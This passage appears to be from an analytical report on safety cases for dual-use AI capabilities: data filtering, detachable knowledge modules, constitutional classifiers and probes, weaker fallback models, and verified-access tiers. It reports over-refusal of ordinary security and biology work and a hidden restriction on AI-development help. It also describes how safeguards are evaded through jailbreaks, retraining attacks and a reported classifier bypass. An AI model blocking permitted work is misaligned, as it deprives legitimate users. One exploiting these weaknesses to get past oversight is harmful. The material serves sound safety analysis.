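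Retraining can quickly recover knowledge that a model already has, but it has to teach missing knowledge from scratch. This makes the attack harder, but someone with enough text and computing power could still do it. A safety case that relies on filtering should therefore specify how much retraining the expected attacker can do.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on deliberately false biology, expecting this to make the true facts harder to learn later. This training brought no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because the models learned enough about the subject, even from false biology, to guess better.

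### What a filtered model can do with a document

A model trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by writing 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and giving the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstract, as intended. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who retrained the model and then gave it the document.

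O'Brien and colleagues point out that if the hazardous text is easy to find, an attacker could read it directly, so a model that repeats it offers limited uplift. That argument is reasonable for facts but less reassuring for skills, because a novice with a difficult paper needs someone to explain what it means for their experiment. The models in this study were also small, and the team stopped training them once the unfiltered one could answer half the WMDP biology questions. A stronger model would presumably make better use of the same document.

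The filtering study gives good evidence that filtering spared the knowledge students need, but almost none about the knowledge gene therapists need. To check for damage to harmless biology, the team used school and college questions, and left out virology and medical genomics because these overlapped too much with the material they were filtering. The WMDP questions also cover viral vectors, which gene therapists rely on. Li and colleagues counted this knowledge as hazardous because they thought the general public had little use for it.

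By the time *Deep Ignorance* appeared, several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much they removed or how they checked the result. Without that information, outsiders cannot count the filtering as evidence of safety.

### Modules that a developer can detach

Filtering produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A company that wanted to offer virology to a vaccine laboratory and withhold it from everyone else would have to train two models, plus another for each further combination of abilities. Training separate models is too expensive at the scale of the leading models.

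Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose getting all the combinations from one training run. They work mainly at AE Studio, a software company, and collaborated with Anthropic. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small group of neurons, or module, to each layer of the network for each dual-use field. The rest of the network is the core.

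Training normally works by showing the model a batch of text, measuring how badly it predicts the next token, and nudging every weight in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The set of nudges is the gradient. GRAM routes it according to the label on the text:

- On ordinary text, the core makes the prediction and learns from it. Now and then a randomly chosen module takes part as well, so that the core gets used to working with or without modules.
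- On virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the result, but the core learns only some of the time, about half in the main experiment.

Virology knowledge tends to build up in the virology module. When the model is in use, each layer's output is the core's output plus the output of every module the developer has switched on. To remove a capability, the developer sets its module's contribution to zero or deletes the module, which researchers call ablation. Each module can be on or off, so one trained model with four modules gives sixteen combinations.

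The developer can choose how often the core learns from hazardous text. Isolation is strongest if it never does, but the model is then somewhat worse at everything it keeps, because some of what a model learns from specialist text is useful elsewhere. If the core always learns from this text, the whole model improves, but ablation removes much less.

### Reading the results: the compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure success by the compute ratio, which compares each model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) with that of a baseline trained normally on all the data. As the baseline trains, its loss on virology text, for instance, falls roughly as *L*(*s*) = *A* / (*s* + *s*₀)^*k*, where *s* is the number of training steps. To score another model, they take its final loss on virology and find the step at which the baseline had the same loss. The compute ratio is that step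 divided by the step matching the baseline's own final loss.

A compute ratio of 1 means the model predicts virology text as well as the fully trained baseline. A ratio of 0.5 means it does as well as the baseline did halfway through training. This doesn't mean it has half the knowledge, because loss falls quickly at first and slowly later. If *k* were 0.1, the loss of a model with a ratio of 0.5 would be only about 7 per cent higher than the baseline's.

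The first experiment used two million children's stories, each with one of 48 topics, and a tiny model of 26 million parameters. Four topics had their own modules. When the researchers kept the module for alien encounters and removed the other three, the score on stories about deadlines fell to 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model trained without those stories. On the 44 ordinary topics, GRAM averaged 0.94 across its configurations and filtering averaged 0.96.

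In one prompt, a boy wakes before dawn to a strange whirring noise outside. When the alien module is on, the model has him find a small glowing alien in the yard. The model still writes a story when the module is ablated, but the boy finds robots working in the fields instead.

Deadlines were the easiest topic to remove. Stories labelled "Eras" stayed at about 0.9 whether the researchers ablated the module or filtered out the stories, presumably because the model had learned from the other stories most of what it needed to predict them.

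### Four dual-use fields

The more realistic experiment used models with 800 million parameters. Their training data was 16 billion tokens of web pages, computer code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens from each of four specialist fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a less common programming language that stood in for specialist software. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with data filtering, with LoRA (small add-ons trained on top of a filtered model) and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about hazardous text. They then retrained each model on a small sample from the removed fields to measure how much of the lost capability returned.

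| Method | Ordinary text | Fields kept | Fields removed | Removed fields after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Filtering plus LoRA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt (unlearning) | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

GRAM performed almost as well as filtering, which needed five separate training runs to produce the same five combinations. LoRA did about as well as GRAM here. But switching on several LoRA add-ons at once lowered performance in every category, while GRAM's modules combined with little loss.

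MaxEnt appeared to be the best of the four methods at removing the capability before retraining, but it was clearly the worst afterwards. A developer who tested only the finished model, without retraining it, would have chosen the one method whose removal didn't last.

The averages hide large differences between fields. With only the virology module on, GRAM's score for Lisp dropped to 0.07, but its score for nuclear physics was 0.65 and for cybersecurity 0.76. The filtered model with a virology add-on had the same problem. It scored 0.72 on cybersecurity, although it had trained on none of the cybersecurity papers in the experiment. It had learned most of what it needed to predict them from ordinary web pages, mainstream code and general science. Lisp has its own syntax, so a model not trained on Lisp learns very little about it from other text. Cybersecurity is harder to separate from other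 material because it is largely about how ordinary software behaves.

### Larger models and missing labels

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other fields. GRAM's score on the removed fields fell from 0.70 in the smallest model to 0.42 in the largest, almost exactly matching filtering. After retraining, the removed fields came back completely in the smallest model but reached only 0.45 in the largest.

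Some of that improvement comes from the design of the test. The retraining sample stayed at about half a million tokens per field while the ordinary training data grew a hundredfold, so the attack became smaller relative to the model. O'Brien and colleagues had used a sample about 600 times as large against their filtered models. Roland and colleagues describe their attacker as limited and expect that one with more data or computing power would recover some of the capability.

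The scores also compare each model with a baseline of its own size. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that a bigger model with a field removed is still better at that field, in absolute terms, than a smaller one. This matters for a safety case because attackers get the same uplift from the model whether or not there is a more helpful version that they can't use.

GRAM also needs training data labelled by field. Nobody can label the amount of text that a leading model uses perfectly, so the researchers tried removing half the labels. Filtering then treated unlabelled virology as ordinary text, and its score on removed fields was 0.85. GRAM let every module learn from unlabelled text and scored 0.60, probably because a module that has specialised in virology picks up most of what there is to learn from further virology, labelled or not. This is GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering, but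 the labels were removed at random. In practice, the hardest documents to label would probably be those where dangerous and harmless work look most alike.

All these experiments measured how well models predict text, not whether they could plan an experiment or break into a server. A small difference in loss might mean a large or a negligible difference in either ability. The researchers also did not study how later training to follow instructions affects the separation, which it might strengthen or weaken. Anthropic wrote in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it had not applied GRAM to any Claude model and was not sure it ever would.

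### Models that anyone can download

Removal is most valuable where other safeguards are weakest, as with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer can't check who the users are, read their requests, close their accounts or make them keep a filter switched on. Users can also train away the model's refusals. But if the knowledge is truly missing from the model, every copy lacks it.

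The question now applies to strong models too. In July 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Amodei wrote on Anthropic's website that month that open-weight models may carry a higher risk of misuse because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply and developers cannot withdraw the weights. He opposed a ban, called for safety tests on all sufficiently capable models before release, and named modular training as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. A developer could train a model with GRAM, delete the dangerous modules, and publish the rest.

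The claim that removal lasts is also hardest to defend for an open release. Attackers can retrain their own copy for as long as they like, feed it any document, and share the result. Unlearning is poorly suited to this setting because further training quickly reverses it. Filtering has the best evidence, but that evidence also shows that every tested defence failed against retraining combined with a supplied document. A company that serves its own model can respond to a new jailbreak within days. If someone finds a cheap way to restore a missing capability in an open model, the developer can fix the next release but not the copies already in circulation. The safety case therefore has to allow, before release, for years of better attacks.

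A capable model might also work out missing knowledge for itself, as a commenter objected under Roland and colleagues' LessWrong post. The reply was that rebuilding a field from supplied text takes extra computing, and that the developer of a closed model could monitor the input and intervene before the model gave dangerous instructions. The computing argument applies to any model, though it will weaken as models get better at reasoning. The monitoring argument doesn't apply to open-weight models.

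For a closed model, detachable modules offer less protection against theft than filtering does. A filtered model contains no hazardous knowledge for a thief to take. A company that uses GRAM to offer virology capabilities to some customers must store the virology module, and a thief who copies the complete weights gets that module too, unless the company stores it separately and secures it better.

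### When the capability is the product

Better engineering could make removal more complete and longer-lasting, and filtering has already made progress on both. But a safety argument based on removal fails when the developer sells the hazardous capability, because removing that capability also removes the useful work.

If customers buy a model to find flaws in software, removing that capability leaves the developer with nothing to sell them. Partial removal that keeps enough skill to satisfy those customers also keeps it available to attackers. Filtering papers on hacking out of the training data would not solve this, since much of the skill seems to come from ordinary code and text about computers.

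In biology, the argument fails again for professional virology, but it holds for the few facts that hardly any customer needs. There is a strong case for leaving those facts out of a model that will be open-weight.

Detachable modules allow a compromise in which the developer removes the capability for most users and keeps it for those who need it. An inability argument might then cover the public version, if the removal is thorough enough. It cannot cover the version with the module switched on, so the developer has to base the safety argument for that version on who the customers are and what they do with the capability.

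## Blocking dangerous requests: classifiers and weaker fallback models

A developer that keeps a hazardous capability in its model can still try to stop most people from using it. The developer can train the model to refuse, or add a classifier, a separate automated system that checks whether a request or answer falls in a forbidden class. Classifiers are quicker to fix after a new jailbreak, because the developer can retrain one without retraining the much larger model.

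### Turning written rules into a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that Anthropic's filters grew out of. The method starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to block and what to allow. In the paper's chemical weapons example, the blocked list includes obtaining and purifying restricted chemicals, while the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. Without the allowed list, the filter would block too much harmless chemistry.

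The developer then turns the rules into a classifier:

1. A language model with no training to refuse writes requests in every category on both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. The developer multiplies these examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known styles of jailbreak. Another model invents new attacks.
3. The developer trains the classifier on all of this, mixed with a large pool of ordinary requests that are known to be harmless.
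4. The developer sets a threshold. The classifier scores each text for how likely it is to be harmful, and the service blocks anything that scores above the threshold.

The 2025 system had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. A chatbot displays its answer while still writing it and can't take back what the user has read, so the second classifier makes a new estimate after every token. Given the first *t* tokens, it estimates

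*p*(the complete answer is harmful | tokens 1 to *t*)

and the service cuts the answer off once *p* passes the threshold. During training, the classifier incurs a penalty at every token for the gap between its estimate and the correct label for the whole text. This pushes it to recognise a harmful answer early.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarded by classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attackers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about CBRN weapons. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused many more requests than later versions did.

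A later version raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. In an automated test, it stopped over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone. The reassuring human test was done on an earlier version, which did not have this low refusal rate.

### Making the filter cheap enough to run on everything

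*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest published version. Testers had found attacks that got past classifiers that checked prompts and answers separately, so the new "exchange" classifier checks them together. Running it on all traffic took 50% more compute than the older system, so the team put a screen that uses little compute in front of it.

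In the final design, this screen is a linear probe, which reads the main model's activations as it writes:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability. The main model already computes its activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. In a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a full classifier. The system then based its decision on a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores.

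The team paid people to attack each of four designs. In the table below, a jailbreak is serious if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
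| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The cost savings are clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the jailbreak rates are based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 successful attacks. At the oldest system's rate, the roughly 198,000 attempts on the newest system would have produced about four serious jailbreaks, so finding only one is weak evidence of improvement.

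The results also depend on who is attacking. None of the paid testers found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts working outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

A successful jailbreak may make the model perform worse. Two attacks on the older filters lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent and 49 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues find this only slightly reassuring, because the gap between the two lower scores suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce performance less.

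### The decision boundary and the safety margin

Requests about hacking range from the plainly harmless, such as fixing a typo in a login page, to the plainly harmful. Ambiguous requests, such as finding flaws in a program, fall in between. The decision boundary is the point on this range where the classifier starts to block requests.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifier to block harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and some that are probably innocent. Blocking this last group provides a safety margin, because when the classifier misjudges a request near the boundary between blocked and allowed requests, that request is usually harmless.

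The margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds: minor jailbreaks, which mostly unlock requests inside the margin; narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour; and universal jailbreaks. A wide margin makes a small breach more likely to be a minor jailbreak, but it offers little protection against a universal one.

Claude Fable 5 launched with a much larger margin than any earlier Claude model. Anthropic retrained the cyber classifier in June 2026, after a reported bypass led to the model's temporary suspension. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding and debugging.

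### One model sold as two products

Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June alongside Claude Mythos 5, which *Behold Mythos!* describes as identical apart from its safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). Anthropic sold Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, to the partners in Project Glasswing at the same price.

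This arrangement lets Anthropic sell the model's other abilities without first solving the dual-use problem. It also means that if Fable 5's safeguards fail, Fable 5 can do anything dangerous that Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic therefore cannot make an inability argument for the public product, however harmless it seems in ordinary use.

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the service sends the request to a less capable fallback model instead of refusing it. At launch, the fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice that the model has changed.

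According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user changes back, and it may switch again if the flagged request is still in it. Developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback.

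Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in under 5 per cent of sessions. The refusal rate in Cunningham and colleagues' trial was far lower, at 0.05 per cent. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one session can contain many requests. The trial's filters also covered only CBRN weapons, while Fable 5's covered most of biology and chemistry as well as hacking.

### How well Fable 5's filters held up

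In Anthropic's own hacking tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress. Those tests included no attempts to evade the classifiers, so they show only that the classifiers recognise undisguised attacks. An outside partner sent single harmful requests with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.

Anthropic ran an external bug bounty, paying people to look for weaknesses, and they found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. This result is useful but limited. If people of the same skill found a universal jailbreak once every 1,000 hours on average, they would still have more than a one-in-three chance of finding none in a 1,000-hour test. Real attackers can also spend far more time between them, especially when a working jailbreak would make them money.

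The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in what Anthropic called a brief initial testing window. This is probably better evidence of what a skilled attacker can do than the bounty is. AISI had not completed the jailbreak, and at the end of June Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, so it aims to make the remaining ones require enough time and resources that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. Even a very good classifier therefore supports only part of the safety case, because the developer also has to show that it would notice an attack in time.

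### Refusals trained into the model

OpenAI also uses classifiers, but for GPT-6 Astra it put more work into the model's own refusals. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The share that got through fell by about four-fifths.

That is a large improvement, though 8.5 per cent would be far too high if refusals were the only safeguard, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and someone who finds a technique that works will reuse it.

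OpenAI therefore adds classifiers that read Astra's activations, much as Anthropic's probe does, and looks for signs of abuse afterwards. The companies test with different attacks, so Astra's refusal rate can't show whether it is better protected than Fable 5. OpenAI expects similar problems for honest users, warning that its safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

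### What the weaker model must be unable to do

Sending flagged requests to a weaker model is safe only if the classifier catches the dangerous requests and the weaker model cannot give dangerous help.

The second premise matters more than it may seem. Suppose the classifier catches a share *q* of malicious requests. Let *S* be the harm when the strong model answers one, and *W* the harm when the weaker model does. The expected harm from each malicious request is then

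(1 − *q*)*S* + *qW*

An outright refusal makes the second term zero. With a fallback, if *q* is 99 per cent, the two terms are equal when *W* is about a hundredth of *S*. A weaker model that gives attackers only 1 per cent as much help would thus double the expected harm compared with refusing outright, because it answers nearly all their requests. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, which should reduce *W*, but the developer has to measure by how much.

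Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported at launch that Opus 4.8, the weaker fallback model, lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. This is an inability argument, so it needs the same kind of evidence as any other, and the developer has to make it again after improving or replacing the fallback model.

Within two months, by August, Fable 5 was sending flagged biology requests to Claude Opus 5, a newer and stronger model. Anthropic justified this by saying that Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 in biology and cannot give a malicious user as much help. The safety case also needs evidence that the help Opus 5 does give is too little to matter.

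Flagged hacking requests still went to Opus 4.8. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 also sends its own flagged hacking requests to Opus 4.8, but answers biology questions itself because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field. Treating the two fields separately is sensible, since a model may be a safe fallback for one but not the other.

Commercial pressure makes the second premise harder to defend. Anthropic prefers fallback because an answer from Opus is "a far better experience than an outright refusal". A more capable fallback model improves that experience for honest users, but it is also harder to show that such a model is useless to attackers.

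### Limits that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a different kind of restriction, which limited its help with building leading AI models, such as designing specialised chips or the systems that train a model across many computers. In the original system card, Anthropic wrote that these limits "will not be visible to the user". Its reasons were that recent models could speed up their own development, and that its terms already forbade using Claude to build competing models.

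AI researchers objected at once. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports complaints that the restriction would slow AI development. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued that if the aim was to slow AI's self-improvement, the company with the best model should stop using it for that work and let everyone else have access.

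The day after the launch, Anthropic said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Anthropic kept the restriction, partly for national security reasons, so the change did not address Howard's objection.

The safety argument for hiding a safeguard is that a visible fallback lets attackers see each time they have failed, which helps them find something that works. But if the model quietly gives worse answers, honest users can't tell whether a bad answer comes from the safeguard or from an ordinary mistake. They may rely on bad work, and they can't report that the filter has wrongly flagged them. Outside researchers would also find it very hard to measure how often a hidden safeguard affects harmless requests, so the public would have to trust the developer's claims about both its benefits and its harms.

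### Why most blocked requests are harmless

When malicious requests are rare, even a very accurate classifier blocks more harmless requests than malicious ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 10 are malicious. If its classifier catches 99 per cent of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless ones, it will block about 10 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

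| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 10 | 999,990 |
| Requests blocked | about 10 | about 10,000 |

Only about one blocked request in 1,000 is malicious. Catching 99.9 per cent of malicious requests would hardly change this, because the classifier already catches nearly all of the ten malicious requests. Blocking only 0.05 per cent of harmless requests would cut false positives to about 500.

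Blocking can still be worthwhile in this example if the harm from one malicious request is more than about 1,000 times the loss from blocking a harmless one. Help with a weapon capable of mass casualties easily meets that condition, while help with a minor computer intrusion may not. A fallback makes the condition easier to meet, because an honest user loses less by getting an answer from a slightly weaker model than by getting no answer.

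The example also shows why a developer should be slow to punish someone for a single blocked request. If malicious users are anywhere near this rare, nearly all the sessions in which Fable 5 fell back to Opus were harmless too.

### Who bears the cost

An average false positive rate doesn't show how unevenly false positives are spread across users. A security engineer may trigger the filter far more often than someone planning a holiday, who may never trigger it. *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's reporting, collected complaints from security specialists shortly after Fable 5's launch. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team said the model refused even to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, a security veteran, said that asking for secure code was enough to trigger a switch to the weaker model.

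These anecdotes can't show how common such errors were. But Suiche's complaint points to a perverse effect in which programmers who ask for secure code may get a less capable model than those who don't mention security.

Biologists fared worse, because the filter blocked almost all their requests at launch. Anthropic replied that it would otherwise have had to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it improved the filter. That is a reasonable defence of a temporary measure, since programmers and lawyers lose nothing when the model won't discuss viruses, but it becomes weaker the longer the measure lasts.

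The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent, using the method Sharma and colleagues had described. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that harmful and dual-use research requests would still generally trigger the classifier. The cut was this large partly because the classifier had blocked so much before.

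Anthropic also charges for certain requests that its classifiers block before the model has begun to answer, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge applies to biology, distillation and AI development, where Anthropic says false positives are rarest. It makes repeated attempts more expensive for attackers, but honest biologists also pay it when the classifiers block their requests.

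Later versions of Fable have blocked fewer requests, partly because the rules changed. Fable 5's classifier treated requests to look for flaws in source code as ambiguous and blocked them, but the September system card for Fable 5.1 says that the model may do this for any user. Anthropic also reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, even though it chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking. Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity.

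The system card uses "false positives" to mean blocked requests that the classifier "is not intended to block". Harmless requests inside the safety margin don't count, because Anthropic means to block them, but blocking them still inconveniences users. The reported false positive rate could therefore fall without much benefit to people whose work lies in the margin.

Fable 5.2, the newest version, came out on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55 per cent fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. A better classifier could achieve both, but a looser rule would also reduce blocks. To tell the two apart, outsiders would need to know which requests the model now answers and how well the new filter performs against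 skilled attackers.

Making the classifier more accurate will not help a virologist whose ordinary work it is designed to block. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations doing beneficial security or biomedical work to apply for Mythos 5.2 through programmes that verify who they are.

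## Giving dangerous capabilities only to verified users

Trusted access means placing fewer restrictions on users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked, often with several tiers of access. The wording of a request rarely shows whether the sender is a thief or a penetration tester, someone companies pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. The developer therefore asks for evidence about users before they send requests.

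The safety argument has four premises:

1. The developer can check who a user is and what they want the capability for.
2. Users who pass the check rarely do harm with it.
3. Their accounts stay in their own hands.
4. People who need the capability for legitimate work can get it.

The last premise is needed because a developer could reduce misuse further by giving the capability to nobody. The developer therefore has to show that the users it admits do enough good to justify the risk.

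A rough calculation shows how much a check can achieve. Suppose a share *p* of applicants are malicious, and the check admits a share *a* of the honest applicants and a share *m* of the malicious ones. The malicious share of admitted users is then

*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)*a*)

If 1 per cent of applicants are malicious, and the check admits 80 per cent of honest applicants but only 2 per cent of malicious ones, about one admitted user in 4,000 is malicious. These numbers are invented, but in general the result depends on how much larger the admission rate is for honest applicants than for malicious ones. A check that malicious applicants pass as easily as honest ones doesn't reduce the proportion of malicious users, however much paperwork it involves. A malicious user who is admitted can also do more damage than one with ordinary access, because the developer has removed restrictions for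 verified users.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out who can use its models for security work that the filters normally block. Until October the programme had a single level of access, for certain Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three levels, which also cover recent Mythos models. Users don't need to join to review code, patch known flaws or sort through security alerts.

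| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
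| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

In the hacking test of Claude Opus 5.5, nearly every task remained blocked under Defense, which permits defensive work, while no tasks were blocked under Red Team Access, which permits authorised attacks.

The proof required also increases. An individual who wants Defense Access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, Anthropic wants evidence that the applicant already does this kind of work. An in-house red team, which attacks its own company's systems, must prove that the company has an established security programme, such as through a current certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. The team must also confirm that someone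 with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and supply certifications, public work or a redacted test report.

An outside testing firm can apply with just one recognised credential, such as recent public credit for finding a catalogued software flaw. Such credit is weak evidence of good intent, since a skilled attacker can find flaws too. But Anthropic warns that meeting the listed requirements doesn't guarantee approval.

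For Specialized Access, an organisation must show that it has authority to test critical systems and must list what it can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify. Anthropic reviews each application in depth with the US government, which had already approved particular customers for Mythos 5 in June 2026.

Members of every tier must protect their accounts. Those with Defense Access must use multi-factor login and replace the keys that connect their software to the model at least every seven days. From 15 December, their login method must also resist phishing. Red Team customers already need phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection. Anthropic's software enforces some of these rules by keeping a workspace inactive until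 its keys comply, but the company relies on customers to attest that they have done the background checks.

The caps on users serve the same purpose, because a small group has fewer accounts to steal and fewer people who might turn malicious. Every administrator counts towards the cap, and an organisation that exceeds it loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with "stated malicious intent". The last rule will mostly stop careless criminals, since few others will state their intent.

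### Lifting a filter and training a more permissive model

OpenAI set out to admit more people. It began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a few organisations. In April it expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests and to examine compiled software without the source code. In May it launched Daybreak, a wider set of security products. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes Daybreak as more open than Anthropic's tightly restricted Mythos, but with access still carefully controlled.

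OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of what each level of access allowed at the time. When a user asks for a working exploit of a published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites, the ordinary GPT-5.5 declines. For a verified defender, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on, but it declines to run the exploit against a live website and offers a safer check instead. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the version for specialised work, builds the tool for attacking the live site and tries it on a test service.

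The request includes the site's address but no evidence that the user owns the site or has permission to attack it. OpenAI has checked the customer, who is responsible for making sure that this attack is authorised. Checking a user's purpose is harder than checking their identity because a penetration tester needs separate permission for each target.

Since August, Daybreak has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the filter around GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves the model unchanged. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained further to refuse less and to do better at some specialised tasks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits together or getting around a login.

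| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filter made almost no difference to these requests, because Sol refused nearly all of them. OpenAI wrote the test around work that Blue isn't meant for, so Blue may still be useful to someone checking a patch, despite the 2 per cent result. The result does help explain why defenders complained about high refusal rates, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports. Some security researchers had kept running into refusals even with GPT-5.5-Cyber.

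GPT-5.6-Cyber, the more permissive model, beat Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits on one benchmark, ExploitGym. Sol did better on the harder ExploitBench under its standard step limit, and it also scored higher at finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI rated both models "High" in cybersecurity, below "Critical". Most of the additional risk from GPT-5.6-Cyber therefore seems to come from its permissiveness rather than greater capability.

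When a check fails, a thief who takes over a Blue account still has to get past Sol's refusals, while a thief with a Red account gets a model that has largely lost them. Someone who stole the weights of GPT-5.6-Cyber would not need to train the refusals away. OpenAI's argument for Red therefore depends much more on the customer being honest and the account being secure.

Anthropic mostly adjusts the safeguards around a shared model, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In the Opus 5.5 test, removing these safeguards restored the model's full performance, so the filter was the main obstacle there. The model itself may still refuse some requests from verified users.

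Blue no longer covers OpenAI's strongest models. Under its current rules, OpenAI lowers refusals on GPT-6 Sol for Blue users but keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra unless their organisation has Red. A newer specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval even for organisations with Red.

### What a check can establish in biology

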